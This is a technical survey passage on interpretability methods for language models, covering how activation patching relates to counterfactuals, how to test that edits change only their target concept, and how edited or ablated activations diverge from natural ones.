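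This criticism seems too strict for a single forward pass. If the variable is the activation and the outcome is the logits, the network's code is the structural model and the prompt is the only disturbance. The researcher already knows the prompt, so has no disturbance to infer, and the patched run gives the exact counterfactual answer. The criticism is stronger when the variable is a concept. A patch meant to change only the landmark's city may also overwrite other information that should have kept its value from the base run, just as the careless patch overwrote b.

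Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching coincides with a counterfactual in transformers. For cases where it doesn't, such as when components are coupled through the residual stream, they ask what minimal "exogenous annotations" would restore the counterfactual meaning. They also ask whether anyone can construct tasks in which interventional and counterfactual answers provably diverge. The two-input network with randomly chosen sources is a small example, since the average is right but half the individual answers are wrong. It needs only the annotation that b is exogenous and must come from the base run. For a concept in a language model, researchers would have to find and annotate everything that shares the patched activations with the concept and affects the output.

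The distinction matters most when people ask about a single event. An average over prompts is enough to show whether disabling a component makes refusals rarer. But Joshi and colleagues point out that safety checks often concern a single event, such as whether a particular output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened.

One study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, placing each claim's method and wording on Pearl's ladder. Probes, which only read activations, counted as association, activation patching counted as intervention, and phrases such as "the circuit" or "the model encodes" counted as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%), and 12.4% used wording two rungs higher.

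Joshi and colleagues report several limits. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations under human oversight, and the papers were not a formal sample. When seven language models classified the same claims, their agreement on the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement), below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. The scheme also took wording at face value, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Reclassifying 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrasing lowered the overall share of claims with a gap to 47%.

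Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the wording, and say it is not evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. Their own materials use "encodes" in two senses. The annotation guide places the word on the counterfactual rung, while the checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. If a researcher used the word in the checklist's sense, to report that a probe can read Y from X, the evidence would support the claim, but under the annotation guide it would still count as two rungs too high.

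## Testing that the target changed and nothing else did

Checking an edit means measuring whether the target has the intended value and whether every other variable at the same point in the computation still has its value from the base run. Changes further downstream don't count against the edit, because they can be effects of the target, like the fall in y after setting a to 0 in the two-input network.

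In language models, researchers often look for side effects in later layers or in the output, where an unexpected change is harder to interpret. Suppose an edit changes a city's country from France to Japan, and the model then places the city in Asia. This is an ordinary effect of the edit if the model works out the continent from the country, but if the model stores the two separately, the edit also changed the stored continent and was therefore fat-handed. The output is the same in both cases, so only a measurement at the place of the edit can distinguish them.

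A thorough test has four steps:

1. *Read back.* Convert the activation to the chosen coordinates before and after the write. Compare the target with its intended value and the other variables with their old ones.
2. *Score separately.* Let the network finish, and record changes in the target concept and in each other concept as separate numbers.
3. *Compare with random edits.* Add random vectors of the same length as the edit, and see how far they move the same concepts.
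4. *Use new material.* Repeat the test on inputs, and preferably also concepts, that played no part in finding the feature.

Reading the features back after an edit is useful because, when features overlap, a reading can differ from the value the researcher just wrote. With the three directions at 120 degrees and a ReLU applied to each reading, the activation d1 = (1, 0) has the readings (1, 0, 0). To set the second feature to 1, a researcher adds d2, which gives the activation (0.5, 0.87) and the readings (0.5, 0.5, 0). The second feature has reached only half its intended value, and the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's encoder may not return the value the researcher put into the decoder.

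The random comparison shows how much disturbance to expect from the size of the edit alone. In 768 dimensions, adding a random vector of length 10 typically changes the reading along any fixed direction of length 1 by about 0.36 (10/√768). If a steering vector of length 10 moves an unrelated reading by 0.3, the size of the edit may be enough to explain the shift, but it would not explain a shift of 3.

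### Cause and isolation scores

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned the two measurements into scores. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A typical test replaces one feature at the last token of "Paris" with its value from a source sentence about Tokyo. If the feature holds the continent, the model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to its value in the source. *Iso* is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the average of *Cause* and *Iso*.

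That average overrates weak edits, because an edit that does nothing scores about 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, or 50% overall. In tests of Llama2-7B on entities held out from training, overwriting the whole activation scored 40.5%, features from a sparse autoencoder 48.6%, and DAS 56.5%. Only methods trained on the results of swaps beat 50%. Canby and colleagues evaluate edits guided by probes. They call the two measurements completeness and selectivity, and combine them with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either is zero. They found a trade-off between the two.

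Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which swapping a larger subspace generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so they added a penalty for changing other attributes. This raised the overall score from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompt templates. Even then, they couldn't separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although they could separate language from continent. All five supervised methods did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model. But every method searched the residual stream at a single token, so the attributes may be easier to separate elsewhere.

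### One score for both measurements

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with a track for locating causal variables. That track mostly uses interchange intervention accuracy, which can cover both measurements if the test pairs are well chosen. In the sum 17 + 25, for example, the hypothesised variable is the carried 1. Replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32, so the tens digit has to change while the ones digit stays the same.

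Other pairs test isolation poorly. On simple multiple-choice questions, overwriting the entire activation scored 100% in its best layer for the variable that holds the answer, since copying everything also copies the answer. The benchmark's version of the city task is stricter because half of its prompts ask about an attribute that should not change. The same overwrite scored close to 50% on that task, about the same as making no edit.

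*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest on this benchmark. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two versions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. The table gives accuracy on the city task in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last row is the simpler of the two entries.

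| What the swap replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| A DAS subspace | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| A DAS subspace with non-linear training | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |

The autoencoder features did no better than neurons. The contest entry improved on DAS by 9 to 12 points on average, but on the carried 1 it scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it non-linearly.

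Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive non-linear method may find a variable the model doesn't have, the problem Sutter and colleagues identified, and they call for further checks. The simpler entry matched the more complex one on cities, which is mildly reassuring because the simpler entry is less able to find a variable that isn't there.

### Side effects on the text

Open-ended writing has no single right answer that an edit should preserve, so in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured whether the text remained coherent. They steered four models towards ten topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an edit as successful if the topic's word appeared in the output. A language model rated the text's grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its ratings correlated with human ratings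 at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model had written the text.

To compare methods fairly, they measured the size of each edit as the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. The logit lens was the most effective method overall. It reads an intermediate activation with the matrix that normally turns the final activation into token scores, and they used an approximate inverse of that matrix to edit the activation. The tuned lens, which adds a learned linear correction, did about as well. With coherence kept within one point of the unedited average, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Asking the model to discuss the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any edit.

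The probes recognised every topic with 100% accuracy on test sentences, but steering along their weights took much larger edits than steering with the lenses. Autoencoder edits were also nearly perpendicular to logit lens edits for the same topic, even when both succeeded. "Increase coffee" was therefore an ambiguous manipulation, which the success rate alone didn't show.

Coherence checks detect general damage, such as the endless repetition that strong edits produced. But they are a poor test of whether only the target changed, because a model can write coherent text about yoga even when the edit also changed the tense and mood.

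### Moving one concept and watching four

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this directly by steering one concept at a time and measuring its effect on several others. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
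- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

One negative fantasy sentence in the past tense was "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land." The grammar also made it possible to control how often two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together.

The researchers trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and first tested how well the features detected concepts. The disentanglement score, which is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them, was high for every kind of autoencoder. The completeness score was low because information about each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a probe typically stopped helping much after about ten. The researchers therefore expected that steering a single feature might change its own concept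 too little but would leave the others unchanged.

To steer a concept, they took the feature whose activation correlated best with it and set that feature to five times its maximum value in the training data. They also added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of all eleven concept values. For each feature they calculated

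selectivity = |change in the target value| / sum of |changes in the values of the other concepts|.

A second score, independence, has the same numerator as selectivity, but its denominator is the changes in the target value when the researchers steered the features for the other concepts. Independence is low when many features change the same concept, whereas low selectivity means that steering a single feature changes many concepts.

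Steering generally moved the target as intended, but it also moved unrelated concepts. Across three kinds of autoencoder, two models and two levels of correlation in the training data, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 and average independence from 0.23 to 0.76. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the other values together moved four times as far as the target. That total covers seven to nine values, so each would have moved about half as far as the target on average. The total is also inflated because it counts a shift from present to past tense twice, once for each value.

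The results varied by concept, and the best individual scores were above 1. The pattern looked similar when the researchers kept the correlation in the training data at only 0.1, so strong correlations there were not the main cause. Choosing the features with the largest estimated effect on the final probes, instead of choosing by correlation, moved the target further but slightly lowered selectivity and independence, so the selection method did not fully explain the problem either.

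They also checked whether the features interacted, by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. An absence of interaction makes side effects predictable but doesn't remove them. Suppose steering the sentiment feature raises the log-odds of science by 0.8, and steering the science feature raises them by 2. Without interaction, steering both raises them by 2.8, but 0.8 of that is still a side effect of steering sentiment.

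A researcher might be able to cancel predictable side effects. If the effects also scale with steering strength, subtracting 0.4 of the science feature would offset the unwanted 0.8. However, this would correct only the concepts the researcher had measured, and Mueller and colleagues did not test it.

They steered most of the autoencoders at a middle layer but measured the results at the final layer, so some of the changes in other concepts could be ordinary downstream effects of the intended change. The grammar varied sentiment and domain separately, but the models learned from other text and may have learned to expect a certain tone in science writing. If so, even a clean edit to the domain would change the sentiment in later layers. Measuring the other concepts at the edited layer would help to distinguish such effects from those of a fat-handed edit. Either way, a researcher who steers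 one of these features can't assume that only its concept will change in the output.

### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

A detector is a direction that measures a concept in an activation, and a lever is a direction that changes the concept when added to the activation. The two directions generally differ. In the earlier example, the features are d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.6, 0.8), and the two concepts are their coefficients. The vector w1 = (1, −0.75) is a perfect detector for the first concept because its dot product is 1 with d1 and 0 with d2. The perfect detector for the second concept is w2 = (0, 1.25).

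Suppose a researcher steers by adding w1. The first coefficient rises by w1·w1 = 1.56, but the second falls by 0.94, since w2·w1 = −0.94. The detector doesn't respond to the second concept at all, but adding w1 changes that concept more than half as much as the first. This happens because w1 contains a negative multiple of d2, which the detector needs to cancel its response to the second concept. Anyone who steers along a probe's weights risks the same side effect. Adding d1 instead raises the first coefficient by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

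Sparse autoencoders have separate directions for reading and writing, so they can avoid this mistake. But they learn both by reconstructing activations with few features, which doesn't test how later layers use the result. A later unit may read along d2, in which case adding d1 still changes its input. A feature can also track a concept in the input that the model doesn't use to produce its output. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who found that the features that detect a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output.

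### Training features to overlap less

If overlap causes some of the side effects, one remedy is to train features with directions closer to perpendicular. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) did this for Gemma 2 2B in *Superposition Without Interference?*. They fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder on mathematics problems while penalising the squared dot products between its feature directions. They then fixed those directions, inserted the autoencoder into the middle of the model, and fine-tuned the model to work with it.

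They justify the penalty with a bound on how far the output after an edit can differ from the output after an ideal isolated edit. For an edit that raises feature j by δ, the part of the bound due to the edit is proportional to

δ² × the sum over other features k of (fj · fk)²,

where fj and fk are feature directions of length 1. The sum is the total squared change in the other readings when δ is 1. As in any overcomplete dictionary, its average has a minimum above zero, which is about 27 for 65,536 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Training can bring the overlaps closer to this minimum, but can't go below it unless some features drop out of use.

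For the main test, they found 12 features for male first names and took 30 word problems about male characters. In each problem, they switched off the feature for the character's name and inserted the feature for one of the other 11 names, which gave 3,960 cases. With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the outputs, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The share of correct answers hardly changed, as expected if the edit affects only the name. In another test, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with a feature that responds to aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated that his letters came to 624 pages a year.

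The evidence on side effects is less consistent, so the gain in isolation seems less secure than the gain in control. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, in order, in the edited text. For names, this share was 0.763 without a penalty and 0.773 with the strictest one, but the two weaker penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730. For animals, it rose from 0.761 to 0.819, and for locations, it stayed at about 0.9.

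With the strictest penalty, the autoencoder also used about two thirds as many features as it did with no penalty, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer features to disturb. Because the researchers retrained the model around the new dictionary, their results show that a model can be made easier to edit cleanly, but not that the original model's features were nearly perpendicular.

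### What "unchanged" can miss

A test of isolation covers only the concepts it measures. Mueller and colleagues measured eleven values, so their probes depend on at most eleven directions of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations. An edit could change the activation along any of the remaining 2,293 dimensions without affecting the probes. Some of those changes might alter the text in ways nobody labeled, such as its formality or its factual claims.

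A probe can also measure the wrong concept. Suppose we train a probe for b in the two-input network only on runs where the inputs are equal. The probe might read a instead and still be right on every training run. It would then show a false side effect on b after an edit that changed only a, and miss the change after an edit that changed only b.

Mueller and colleagues reduced this risk by training their final-layer probes on sentences in which the four concepts varied independently. They also confirmed that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. But those checks used unedited activations. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may produce an activation unlike any the probe has seen, and a linear probe will still give an output for it, with no indication that the output may be unreliable. Whether the network itself still behaves normally on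 such an activation is a separate problem.

A method can also pass the test because it was trained on the attributes being tested. In *RAVEL*, Huang and colleagues trained their improved version of DAS on the same attributes they later used to score isolation, although with different entities or prompt templates. Training could have moved the side effects into attributes they didn't score. A stricter test would leave one attribute, such as a city's time zone, out of training and then check whether swapping the country feature changes it more than a random edit of the same size does.

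## Edits that leave the network's natural states

An edit can set its target exactly and leave every other measured concept unchanged, yet still put the network in a state that no input would produce. The *natural distribution* is the distribution of activations that the unedited network produces on a stated set of inputs, and *divergence* is an edited activation's departure from it. Whether a clean intervention must avoid divergence depends on the claim it is meant to support.

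There is a good argument that a clean intervention doesn't have to keep the network in its natural states. Suppose the two-input network only receives equal inputs, so its natural states (a, b) are (0,0), where y is 0, and (1,1), where y is 1. AND, OR and copying a all fit these two runs. Setting a to 1 in the run (0,0) creates the state (1,0), which the network never reaches on its own. The output stays at 0, which rules out OR and copying a. A do-operation is meant to break natural dependencies such as the one between a and b, and the network's equations give an output for any values of the two.

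Ordinary patching may even break too few dependencies. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) consider a component P that feeds a later component Q, with outputs summarised by the numbers p and q. Suppose q normally equals mp + c. Patching P alone moves the state along that line, because Q recomputes, while patching Q alone leaves p at its original value p0. The interaction term (p − p0)(q − mp − c) is zero in both cases, so a researcher can reveal it by patching both components at once, but not by patching one at a time, however often they repeat the experiment.

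In trained models the line is only approximate, so the term is small instead of zero. In 171 of 185 runs with GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the term's mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching. Kadu and colleagues also tested a Name Mover head and one of the earlier heads that direct its attention. In the median run, changing the earlier head shifted the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its usual size. Their test had to hold the Name Mover's output fixed while the earlier head changed, although the two normally change together.

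The argument on the other side is that a claim about how a network normally works needs evidence from states in which it works normally. Setting a to 2, for example, switches on the second unit, which contributes to none of the natural runs. This doesn't make the edit fat-handed, since everything that changed did so because of a. The trouble is that the researcher tested one state and drew a conclusion about others. To support a claim about normal operation, an edit has to reach a natural state, or the researcher needs some reason to think the same computation takes place in both. (What counts as natural also depends on the inputs. If all four pairs occur, (1,0) is an ordinary state.)

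### Why patching so often diverges

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Grant and colleagues prove that patching produces divergence for most shapes of natural distribution. For example, activations with two coordinates might fill a disc of radius r, with one natural point r to the right of the centre and another r above it. Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives a point that is both r to the right and r above. Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, which is well outside the disc. Such pairs are the worst cases. If the points fill the disc evenly and the researcher pairs them at random, roughly one patch in ten lands outside.

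Their general theorem describes the sets of states that patching can never leave, whichever coordinates the researcher swaps. Such a set must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take, because a researcher could build any of them by patching one coordinate at a time. Among convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify. The four natural states of the two-input network don't form a convex set, but they include every combination of values, so patching a or b between them always gives one of the four. When the inputs are always equal, only (0,0) and (1,1) remain, and patching a from (1,1) into (0,0) gives (1,0), which is outside the set.

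The theorem says nothing about how far patches stray in practice, so Grant and colleagues measured the divergence of three methods in models of the Llama family:

- *Mean-difference patching*, which adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They examined 100 contexts at four token positions in every layer.
- *Sparse autoencoders*, which replace an activation with its reconstruction. They compared 2,000 reconstructions with natural activations.
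- *DAS*, which swaps a learned subspace. They compared 1,000 swapped activations with natural ones.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural activations exceeded the distance between two sets of natural activations. They add that this doesn't make the methods invalid or the conclusions drawn from them wrong.

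The earth mover's distance compares whole sets of states, so it can be 0 even when individual runs change. For example, if a researcher flips the value of a in every run of the two-input network, the result is the same four natural states in a different order.

### Divergence that has no effect

Some departures from the natural distribution never affect the output. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 makes no difference, since W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ. Its *behavioural null-space* on a set X of activations is

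N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

In the two-input network, let ψ be the computation from (a, b) to y, and let X be the four natural states. Adding (−1, 1) preserves a + b, on which the first unit depends, and lowers a, which keeps the second unit off. The output y stays the same from all four states, so (−1, 1) belongs to the null-space. Starting from (1, 1), this edit leads to (0, 2), which no input produces. The first unit is then 1, the second is 0 and y is 1, as in the run (1, 1), so the edit is harmless as a way of setting the sum to 2.

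Adding the opposite vector, (1, −1), to (1, 1) gives (2, 0), where the second unit switches on and y rises to 2. An edit can therefore be safe in one direction and unsafe in the opposite one, so the behavioural null-space, despite its name, need not be a linear subspace.

Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. The state (0,2) is good evidence that the first unit responds to the sum. It would be misleading evidence about AND, because a researcher who took b = 2 to mean "the second input is on" would conclude that one input is enough. Similarly, if a later unit computes h1 − h2, adding 2 to both activations doesn't change the result but does change what each contributes, so the edit is harmless only if the claim is about the unit's output rather than h1's contribution. Grant and colleagues also note that a researcher may want to edit inside the null-space to confirm that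 such edits have no effect.

They suggest a practical check for settings where the null-space covers everything the researcher regards as harmless:

1. Find the natural activations nearest to the edited one.
2. Fit a flat surface through them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which they vary most.
3. Take v to be the part of the edited activation that sticks out of this surface.
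4. Add v to many other natural activations, and call it harmless if the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

The result holds only for the activations in step 4. In the two-input network, (1, −1) would pass if the researcher tested it only on runs where a is 0, but it would fail on the other two runs.

### What to write when removing a component

Divergence is especially hard to avoid in ablation, because no natural value of an activation means "this component is absent". Researchers have to substitute a value, usually zero, the component's mean activation, its activation on a randomly chosen input, Gaussian noise, or a constant found by optimisation.

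*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can lower a model's performance. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers need. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that later layers respond as they would to a different input, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A researcher measuring how much a component matters wants only the effect of deletion.

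Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the new value is independent of the input. Writing zero, the mean or a randomly resampled value meets this definition. Adding noise to the existing value doesn't, because some of the original information remains. Their method, optimal ablation, writes the constant that gives the lowest expected loss, measured against the unedited model's predictions. No other total ablation can have a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. Since the optimal constant carries no information about the input either, they attribute any additional loss under another total ablation to spoofing.

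The table compares five replacements for a in the two-input network, with all four inputs equally common and mean squared error as the loss. The last column covers GPT-2 small on the task of supplying the right name. It gives the loss under the optimal constant divided by the loss under each method, for the median attention head or feedforward layer.

| Replacement | Value written to a | Loss, two-input network | Optimal loss as a share of this one, GPT-2 small |
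|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.125 | 33% |
| Resampled | 0 or 1 at random | 0.25 | 18% |
| Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread | Any number | 0.31 | – |
| Optimal constant | 0.5 | 0.125 | 100% |

In the two-input network, resampling has twice the loss of writing the mean, even though resampling always leaves the network in a natural state and writing the mean never does. Half of the resampled values are wrong for the input, and the first unit responds to them as it would to a different input. So staying within the natural distribution doesn't prevent spoofing. Gaussian noise does worst, partly because 16% of draws exceed 1 and switch on the second unit. Judging from the figures for GPT-2 small, spoofing accounts for about nine tenths of the measured effect of zeroing the median component, and two thirds of the effect of writing its mean.

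Nothing in optimal ablation keeps the constant close to natural activations, so gradient descent could find a value that lowers the loss by switching on something that natural runs never use. The evidence from GPT-2 small is fairly reassuring. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the new value from a matched prompt with different names. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation. Mueller and colleagues used optimal ablation as one source of replacement values in their benchmark, starting each vector at the mean and training it for up to 1,000 steps.

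Researchers also add Gaussian noise earlier in the network, to the encoding of a key word, to spoil a prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the word for a similar one. On normal prompts, the Name Mover heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention. A swap preserved the pattern with the names exchanged. After noise, the two names received 0.26 and 0.21. This even split might be the normal response when the repeated name is unreadable, so it doesn't prove a malfunction. Stronger evidence came from restoring the outputs of the heads that direct the Name Movers' attention. This brought back the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise had evidently disturbed something else as well. In a test of factual recall, noise also produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence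 of abnormal states tentative, and recommend swapping words wherever the prompts allow it. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer to take values from other prompts, which lets researchers control what differs between the runs and tends to cause less divergence.

Later work has made the choice of replacement look more important. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied circuits, the sets of components that researchers credit with a particular task. A common test ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the model can still do the task. Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier studies had each used a different procedure, and that apparently minor changes to the procedure could greatly change a circuit's score. Replacing activations with means or resampled values removes only what varies across the chosen prompts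 and preserves what is constant, so the choice of replacement helps determine what task the circuit has to perform.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation as a workable compromise but concedes that it can take a model out of distribution. In early experiments for that paper, a stricter test, in which a supposedly irrelevant component may take any natural value, was much harder for circuits to pass. Some researchers now repeat their experiments with other replacements. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its experiments with the mean because zero is an arbitrary value to the model, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares removing attention heads with patching the same heads in two directions.

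Some methods are less sensitive to the choice of replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways of finding backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60 with zero as the replacement and 0.75 with the mean. The paper's own method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with each of four replacements: zero, the mean, resampled values and Gaussian noise. Agreement across replacements makes a result less likely to be an artefact of one of them, although all four could share a fault.

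### How far is too far?

Researchers can report divergence by comparing each edited activation with the original. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the original lengths. For pairs of natural activations, the middle 90% of cosine similarities ran from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios ran from 0.90 to 1.11. The paper concludes that the edits stayed within the natural range. The length ratios support this, but the reported cosine threshold is too loose to confirm it, because a similarity of 0.992 would be above 0.99 and still below the natural range.

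Cosines this close to 1 usually mean that all the activations share a large common component, which can keep the cosine high even after a large edit. Suppose every natural activation is a shared vector of length 100 plus an individual part of length 5. Two activations whose individual parts are perpendicular have a cosine of 0.998. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10, twice the length of the individual part, still leaves a cosine of 0.995 with the original. The same paper's better argument against general disruption is that its edits caused similar divergence at several token positions but had the expected effect at only one of them.

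The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem by measuring each direction relative to its natural spread. For an activation x, it is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. In one dimension, D is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off of 2 seems sensible. But in d dimensions, D² is the sum of d squared deviations that each average 1. Points from a Gaussian distribution therefore lie near √d, and hardly any lie close to the mean.

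Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, includes a Mahalanobis check that flags patched activations far from the natural ones. The activations of the models in the paper have 4,096 dimensions. If they were Gaussian and the covariance estimate were accurate, natural activations would lie near 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a cut-off of 2 would flag practically all of them. (An accurate estimate is itself difficult. With 4,096 samples or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse unless the researcher adjusts it.)

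Raising the cut-off to 66 would stop the false alarms but miss some very unnatural edits. Mean ablation of the whole activation gives D = 0, which passes any upper limit even though no natural activation lies near the mean. If a typical activation is at the mean along one direction and an edit moves it 10 standard deviations along that direction, D rises only from 64 to √(4,096 + 100), or about 64.8. A safer test takes its cut-offs from natural activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ, flags distances that are too small as well as too large, and checks the edited direction separately.

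Nadaf's library also classifies the edits it flags as harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. This is a poor guide, because researchers also expect a large effect from a successful edit. Other measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural activation or to a flat surface through its neighbours, don't assume a Gaussian distribution. But none of these distances measures what the divergence does later in the network. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances were poor at detecting edits that succeed through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

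### Moving edited activations back

One repair is to project the edited activation onto the natural ones, for instance by moving it to the nearest point on a surface fitted through its neighbours, but this can undo the intervention or change other variables. In the two-input network with equal inputs, do(a = 1) in the run (0,0) gives (1,0), which is equally far from the two natural states, (0,0) and (1,1). Moving it to (0,0) cancels the edit, while moving it to (1,1) also changes b, which makes the edit fat-handed.

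In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) replace the fitted surface with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. They trained it on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. To correct a steered activation z, they rescale it, mix it with random noise ε to get 0.5z + 0.5ε, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit.

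To check that the diffusion model had learned the distribution of real activations, its samples were compared with them using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. On the smaller Llama model, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for the samples and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, while two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the samples were still closer than the reconstructions, but by a narrower margin (5.93 against 6.91), and two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart.

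The correction also improved steering. Luo and colleagues steered the larger model along 500 randomly chosen autoencoder directions and had a language model rate the text. At equal fluency, text produced with corrected edits expressed the intended concept more strongly. In a separate test of sentiment steering, the gains grew with the computing power used to train the diffusion model. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models of protein sequences.

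That is an improvement for someone who only wants fluent text with a certain tone, but it is less satisfactory as a causal experiment, because the diffusion model may change anything in the activation that looks unusual. If scientific text in its training data tends to have a neutral tone, it might correct an edit towards science by making the tone more neutral. Correcting an unedited activation also raises the language model's loss slightly, by 0.05 on the larger model. A fair comparison would therefore apply the same correction to the base run and measure the other concepts both before and after correction. Luo and colleagues list further limits: their method treats each token separately, covers one layer at a time, and can't use the original activation while removing the noise.

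Grant and colleagues try to prevent divergence during the search for a feature instead of correcting it afterwards. Their *counterfactual latent loss* compares each edited activation ĥ with a target h_CL, the average of natural activations that already have the variable values the edit should produce. For example, if a swap should give "plural subject, past tense", the target is an average over natural runs with a plural subject and the past tense. The loss is

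L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

which rewards being close to the target and pointing the same way. DAS then minimises ε·L_CL + L_DAS, where L_DAS is its usual loss for matching the predicted behaviour and ε sets the balance. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of swaps.

A second version applies the loss only within the subspaces that carry the causal variables, and can replace the behavioural loss. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. The meaningful dimensions placed ten classes on a two-by-five grid, and a small network learned to tell the classes apart. The new loss reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007. Interchange intervention accuracy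 on classes absent from training rose only from 0.997 to 0.9988, because ordinary DAS had left almost no room for improvement.

The new loss did better in a harder test, where the coordinates were trained on a tightly spaced group of classes and tested on a widely spaced one, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the group not used for training was about 0.034 lower for each 0.1 increase in the earth mover's distance, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. The runs used three different combinations of losses, which could have affected both quantities, so this correlation doesn't show that divergence caused the errors.

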